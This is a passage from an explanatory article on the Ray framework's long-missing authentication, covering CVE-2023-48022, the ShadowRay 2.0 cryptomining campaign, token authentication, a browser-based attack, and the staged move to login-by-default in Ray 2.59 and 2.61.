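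Both explanations could be true. Leaving out a login protects users if having one would make them careless. But if a login is merely hard to build, then Anyscale agrees that Ray should have one, and users bear the risk while they wait. The second explanation fits better with Anyscale's promise in 2023 to add authentication eventually.

Oligo called Ray "truly an awesome open-source framework", praised Anyscale's security team for responding quickly and cooperating fully, and presented the delay as a difficult trade-off between security and usability. It also told readers that "the technical burden of securing open source is yours", which is close to Anyscale's position.

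### What each company sells

Each company's position also suited its business. Oligo sells software that monitors programs while they run. In its post, it argued that tools that only inspect code can't find shadow vulnerabilities, recommended monitoring running systems, and invited readers to book a briefing. Anyscale sells a fully managed version of Ray, as Dark Reading noted in 2023. This paid service has a built-in login, so it became more attractive the more work operators had to do to secure the free version themselves.

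These interests are a reason to check claims that only one company could make, such as Oligo's totals and Anyscale's account of its customers. They matter less for the OSV gap because OSV's maintainers confirmed it. However, Leitschuh, who got the gap fixed, also works for a security vendor, Socket.

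## 2025 and 2026: a second campaign, and authentication becomes the default

On 18 November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign against exposed Ray clusters. Three days later, Anyscale announced the login it had promised in 2023. Users had to turn it on, but over the following year Ray's maintainers began to make it the default.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attributed the new attacks to a group operating as IronErn440, which they considered unrelated to the 2024 intruders. Like the earlier intruders, the group mined cryptocurrency, but it made better use of Ray. It used Ray's scheduler to start its program on every machine in a cluster. When a command failed, the attackers could read the error message in the job log and try again. They used only about 60% of a cluster's processors, which made owners less likely to notice.

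Once the attackers could reach the Jobs API, they didn't need a bug in Ray's code. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledged this, writing that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". Anyscale had been making much the same point since 2023. But Lumelsky and Elbaz also called the situation "a configuration vulnerability at scale", applying the word "vulnerability" to the way people deploy Ray. By then the two companies largely agreed on how the attacks worked, but they still disagreed about whether a mistake that so many operators make should be considered a flaw in the software.

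Lumelsky and Elbaz also wrote that the wider security community treats the flaw as a legitimate vulnerability, citing its presence in MITRE ATT&CK, the NVD and OSV. This is weak support, because neither the NVD nor OSV had ruled on Anyscale's objection. The NVD republishes disputed entries, and OSV had stopped filtering them out only about three months earlier.

### How many servers were exposed

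Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000 in their introduction and at over 200,000 later. They compared this with "the few thousand" they had seen in their first investigation. According to one chart caption, the rise was tenfold, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. In 2024, the Oligo team had told TechTarget about 500 exposed addresses. Depending on the baseline, exposure grew by a factor of ten to several hundred.

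The charts use data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that some of the servers are honeypots and that they confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised. They don't give the size of either group.

Honeypots can badly distort such a count. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source gateway that companies put between their applications and the AI models they pay for. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on Shodan in February 2026. A second scan in August found more than 85,000, but most of those appeared to be honeypots or test systems, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). Honeypots may have inflated Oligo's figure for Ray too. That figure is good evidence that exposed clusters had not gone away, but weak evidence of how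 many real organizations were running them.

### How token authentication works

Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication, which uses one secret string as the password for a whole cluster. Every node and client needs a copy. Clients send the token with each request, and Ray rejects any request whose token does not match the one the cluster started with. In a browser, the user pastes the token into a prompt, and the browser stores it for up to 30 days.

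The check applies to the dashboard, the Jobs API and Ray Client. Saglam explained that it also applies to the internal services that nodes use to coordinate. These include the process that the user on Ray's forum could not stop from listening on every network interface. Some communication between processes on the same machine is exempt. Ray's *Token Authentication* notes that developers must add the check by hand to any new web service. A future service could therefore ship without it by accident.

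A shared secret has some obvious limits:

- **Permissions:** Everyone with the token can do everything, so the university lab still couldn't give its collaborator abroad read-only access. For Kubernetes, Ray has a separate option that lets an administrator grant access user by user.
- **Expiry:** The token never expires, and a cluster keeps the same one for as long as it runs. To shut out a former member, the lab would have to restart the cluster with a new token and give that token to everyone else.
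- **Encryption:** The token travels in readable form over an ordinary web connection, so someone who can watch the traffic can copy it. Ray's maintainers recommend a secure network or TLS encryption for this reason.

### "Opt-out", but switched off

In the announcement of 21 November, Saglam wrote that token authentication would "ship as an opt-out to ease migration" and would become the default in a later release. These statements conflict, because an opt-out feature is on by default. According to the same post, users had to turn the feature on by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`, so Saglam probably meant "opt-in", the term used in Anyscale's later post. Someone who read only the announcement could have upgraded and wrongly assumed that authentication was on.

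Three days is far too short for Oligo's report to have prompted the feature, because the change affected nearly every part of Ray that accepts requests. NewReleases' *github ray-project/kuberay v1.5.1* shows that KubeRay, the separate tool for running Ray on Kubernetes, also supported tokens by about 21 November. Work on both must have begun before Oligo published, although Saglam doesn't say when. Oligo's 2024 report may have influenced the decision, as may the private report of a browser attack that the same release fixed, but Anyscale's 2023 promise is also enough to explain it.

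Jonathan Leitschuh, who had got the OSV gap fixed that summer, reported the switched-off login as a separate vulnerability, which became CVE-2025-34351. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. A stranger who can reach the Jobs API can do exactly what CVE-2023-48022 describes, but the stated cause is now that the login is off by default. In 2023 Anyscale could argue that checking identities was not Ray's job, but by late 2025 Ray had a login that Anyscale recommended, so it was much harder to justify leaving it off.

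Unlike the vendor's note in the old entry, the one in the new entry contains no objection, only Anyscale's plan to enable tokens by default and its advice to turn them on in the meantime. The new entry is also consistent with the CVE Program's 2024 guidance on insecure default settings, which came out after MITRE published the old entry. Another 2025 advisory, about running code on Ray 2.9.3 to 2.40.0, was dropped as a duplicate of CVE-2023-48022, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Ray package*. Leitschuh's report was presumably kept separate because it was about the default setting.

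However, VulnCheck's entry names only version 2.52.0 as affected, and OSV's copy of GitHub's entry for the older CVE stops at 2.49.2. Ray 2.56.1 came out in July 2026, according to NewReleases' *github ray-project/ray ray-2.56.1*, and still had the login off by default. A scanner that matched version numbers against these two lists would flag 2.52.0 but not 2.56.1, although both are equally exposed by default.

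### An attack from inside the trusted network

In its 2023 argument, Anyscale assumed that an operator could keep attackers out by controlling the network. CVE-2025-62593, which Ray's maintainers published and fixed in November 2025, is a good test of that assumption.

Suppose a student in the university lab runs Ray on a laptop for testing. The dashboard listens only on localhost, and the student has followed all of Anyscale's network advice. The student then visits a malicious website, or an ordinary one with a malicious advertisement; OSV (2025) mentions both routes. The page's code runs in the student's browser, on the same machine as Ray and therefore inside the security boundary. In affected versions, that code could submit a job, and Ray would run it.

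Ray's developers had anticipated something like this, so Ray tried to recognize and reject requests from web pages. In Firefox and Safari, however, a page could disguise its requests, and attackers could combine this with a known way of confusing a browser about which site it is talking to. Saglam explained that the attack did not work in Chrome because Chrome did not allow the disguise.

A firewall doesn't help the student, because the student's own browser makes the connection. The student could tighten the boundary only by not browsing the web on that laptop. Otherwise, only Ray or the browser could stop the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the rule in Ray's documentation that operators must enforce security outside the cluster. Anyscale can reply that the attack comes from a page outside the boundary and crosses it, which is why it accepted this report and disputes the older one.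 That position is consistent, but it means that Ray itself has to enforce part of the boundary.

The advisory summarized by GitLab attributes this flaw to the "longstanding decision by the Ray Development team" not to authenticate important parts of the software. Saglam wrote that upgrading to 2.52.0 or later is "the entire remediation", since that release has better browser checks that work without a token. That is correct for this flaw, but such checks protect only the requests that developers remember to cover. GitLab's list includes a 2026 advisory in which Ray's browser checks covered requests that create or change things but not requests that delete them, so a malicious page could delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve. Requiring a token would have stopped this attack as well as the earlier one.

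CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix. Federal agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it, as reported in The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI*. The flaw mainly endangered developers' own machines, but attackers could also use it against Ray on nearby machines, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026).

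Two days after the listing, Saglam called tokens "a direct and effective control" against this kind of browser attack, because a malicious page can neither read nor guess the token. Saglam still told users to keep a tight network perimeter, and described isolation and authentication as "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other". This was a limited change from Anyscale's position in 2023, when the company feared that a login would give users only a facade of security but accepted it as a possible extra layer.

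Anyscale no longer withheld the login for fear that it would make users careless. It now recommended tokens on laptops as well as in production, and said it was working to turn them on for everyone. Saglam offers no evidence that the earlier fear was wrong, and it may have been partly right. Ray's token guide now warns users not to expose clusters directly to the internet "without encryption". Some readers will take that to mean that a cluster with a token and encryption is safe to expose, which is the kind of confidence Anyscale was worried about.

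### The default changes in two steps

Ray 2.59 turned on token authentication by default for local clusters. It came out after 19 August 2026, when Saglam still described tokens as opt-in, and Ray's documentation covered the new behavior by 16 November. The maintainers plan to extend the default to all clusters in Ray 2.61. The details come from the development version of Ray's documentation and could still change. Ray 2.61 was not out on 29 November, when the current release on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, was 2.60.1.

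| How the cluster starts | From 2.52.0 | From 2.59 | Planned for 2.61 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A script starts Ray on the user's own machine | No login unless the user turns it on | Login on; Ray creates a token if none exists | Same as 2.59 |
| A user runs `ray start --head`, and a token exists | No login unless the user turns it on | Login on | Login on |
| A user runs `ray start --head`, and no token exists | No login | Starts without a login and logs a warning | Refuses to start |
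| `ray up` launches a cluster on cloud machines | No login unless the user sets it up | No login unless the user sets it up | Login on; Ray creates a token if needed and copies it to the nodes |

The third row matters most for the dispute. Suppose the university lab runs Ray 2.59 in a container on a rented cloud machine. A fresh container usually has no token, so `ray start --head` would start an open cluster and write a warning to a log that may go unread. If someone then opened port 8265 to share graphs, the lab would be as exposed as it was in 2023. Ray 2.59 therefore adds the most protection to clusters that were already hard to reach, though the browser attack shows that they needed it too.

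In 2.61, the same command would fail until someone created a token or turned authentication off. To turn it off, users have to set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on every node and every client. The head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. If a client and a cluster have different settings, Ray rejects the connection rather than running without authentication. A user could still disable authentication to get rid of the error, and someone writing a deployment template could disable it for everyone who copies the template, much as happened with 0.0.0.0.

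The new default also makes work for people whose clusters were already safe, because they have to copy the token to every worker, client and monitoring tool. Some will have followed Bishop Fox's advice and put a proxy with its own login in front of the dashboard. If they opt out of tokens, Ray will reject any request that still carries the proxy's login details, so they may have to reconfigure the proxy. This extra work lends some support to Oligo's 2024 account, in which Anyscale had put off adding a login partly because it might break existing setups.

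None of this protects a cluster that stays on an old version. Saglam told users to look for forgotten copies of Ray in container images, automated test machines, long-running notebooks and files that pin software versions.

### The original CVE entry in 2026

The entry for CVE-2023-48022 has changed much less than Ray has. In June 2026, NVD's page still had the "disputed" label, the two original version numbers and the wrong classification. The description had a new sentence stating that users of version 2.52.0 and later "can choose to use token authentication". That sentence refers to users "within that environment", meaning the strictly controlled network that Anyscale requires, although people without such a network need authentication more.

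CISA had apparently not added CVE-2023-48022 to its catalogue of exploited flaws by then. The NVD puts a notice on the page of each flaw in that catalogue, and the June copy of this flaw's page has none. CISA listed the browser attack two months later but seems to have left out the older flaw, which was behind two documented campaigns. Leitschuh's explanation, that CISA wants a clear action for organizations to take, would account for this, since the browser attack had a patch. Since November 2025 it has been a less convincing reason to leave out the older flaw, because users can now upgrade and turn on token authentication.

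### A login can fail too

LiteLLM always had a login, but it did not protect every user. Of the 3,074 gateways in Wiz's February scan, 294, or 9.6% (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*), accepted the example administrator key printed in LiteLLM's setup guide. Anyone with that key can read the credentials for every AI provider that the company pays for through the gateway.

The Hacker News reported that the 294 gateways had two problems. On 103, the operator had kept the example key, so the login worked but the password was public. The setup guide tells operators to replace the key before any real use. Ray avoids this problem by generating a token for each user instead of printing one for people to copy.

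On the other 191, the operator had set no key, and the gateway would have accepted anything. This is closer to Ray's defect. Before version 1.82.0-stable, LiteLLM gave full administrator rights to every request if it started without a key. LiteLLM's security policy lists such setup mistakes as "explicitly not in scope", which resembles Anyscale's position in 2023. The maintainers changed the behavior anyway, without a CVE. Ray 2.59 still starts an open cluster when someone runs `ray start --head` without a token, but version 2.61 is planned to refuse to do so.
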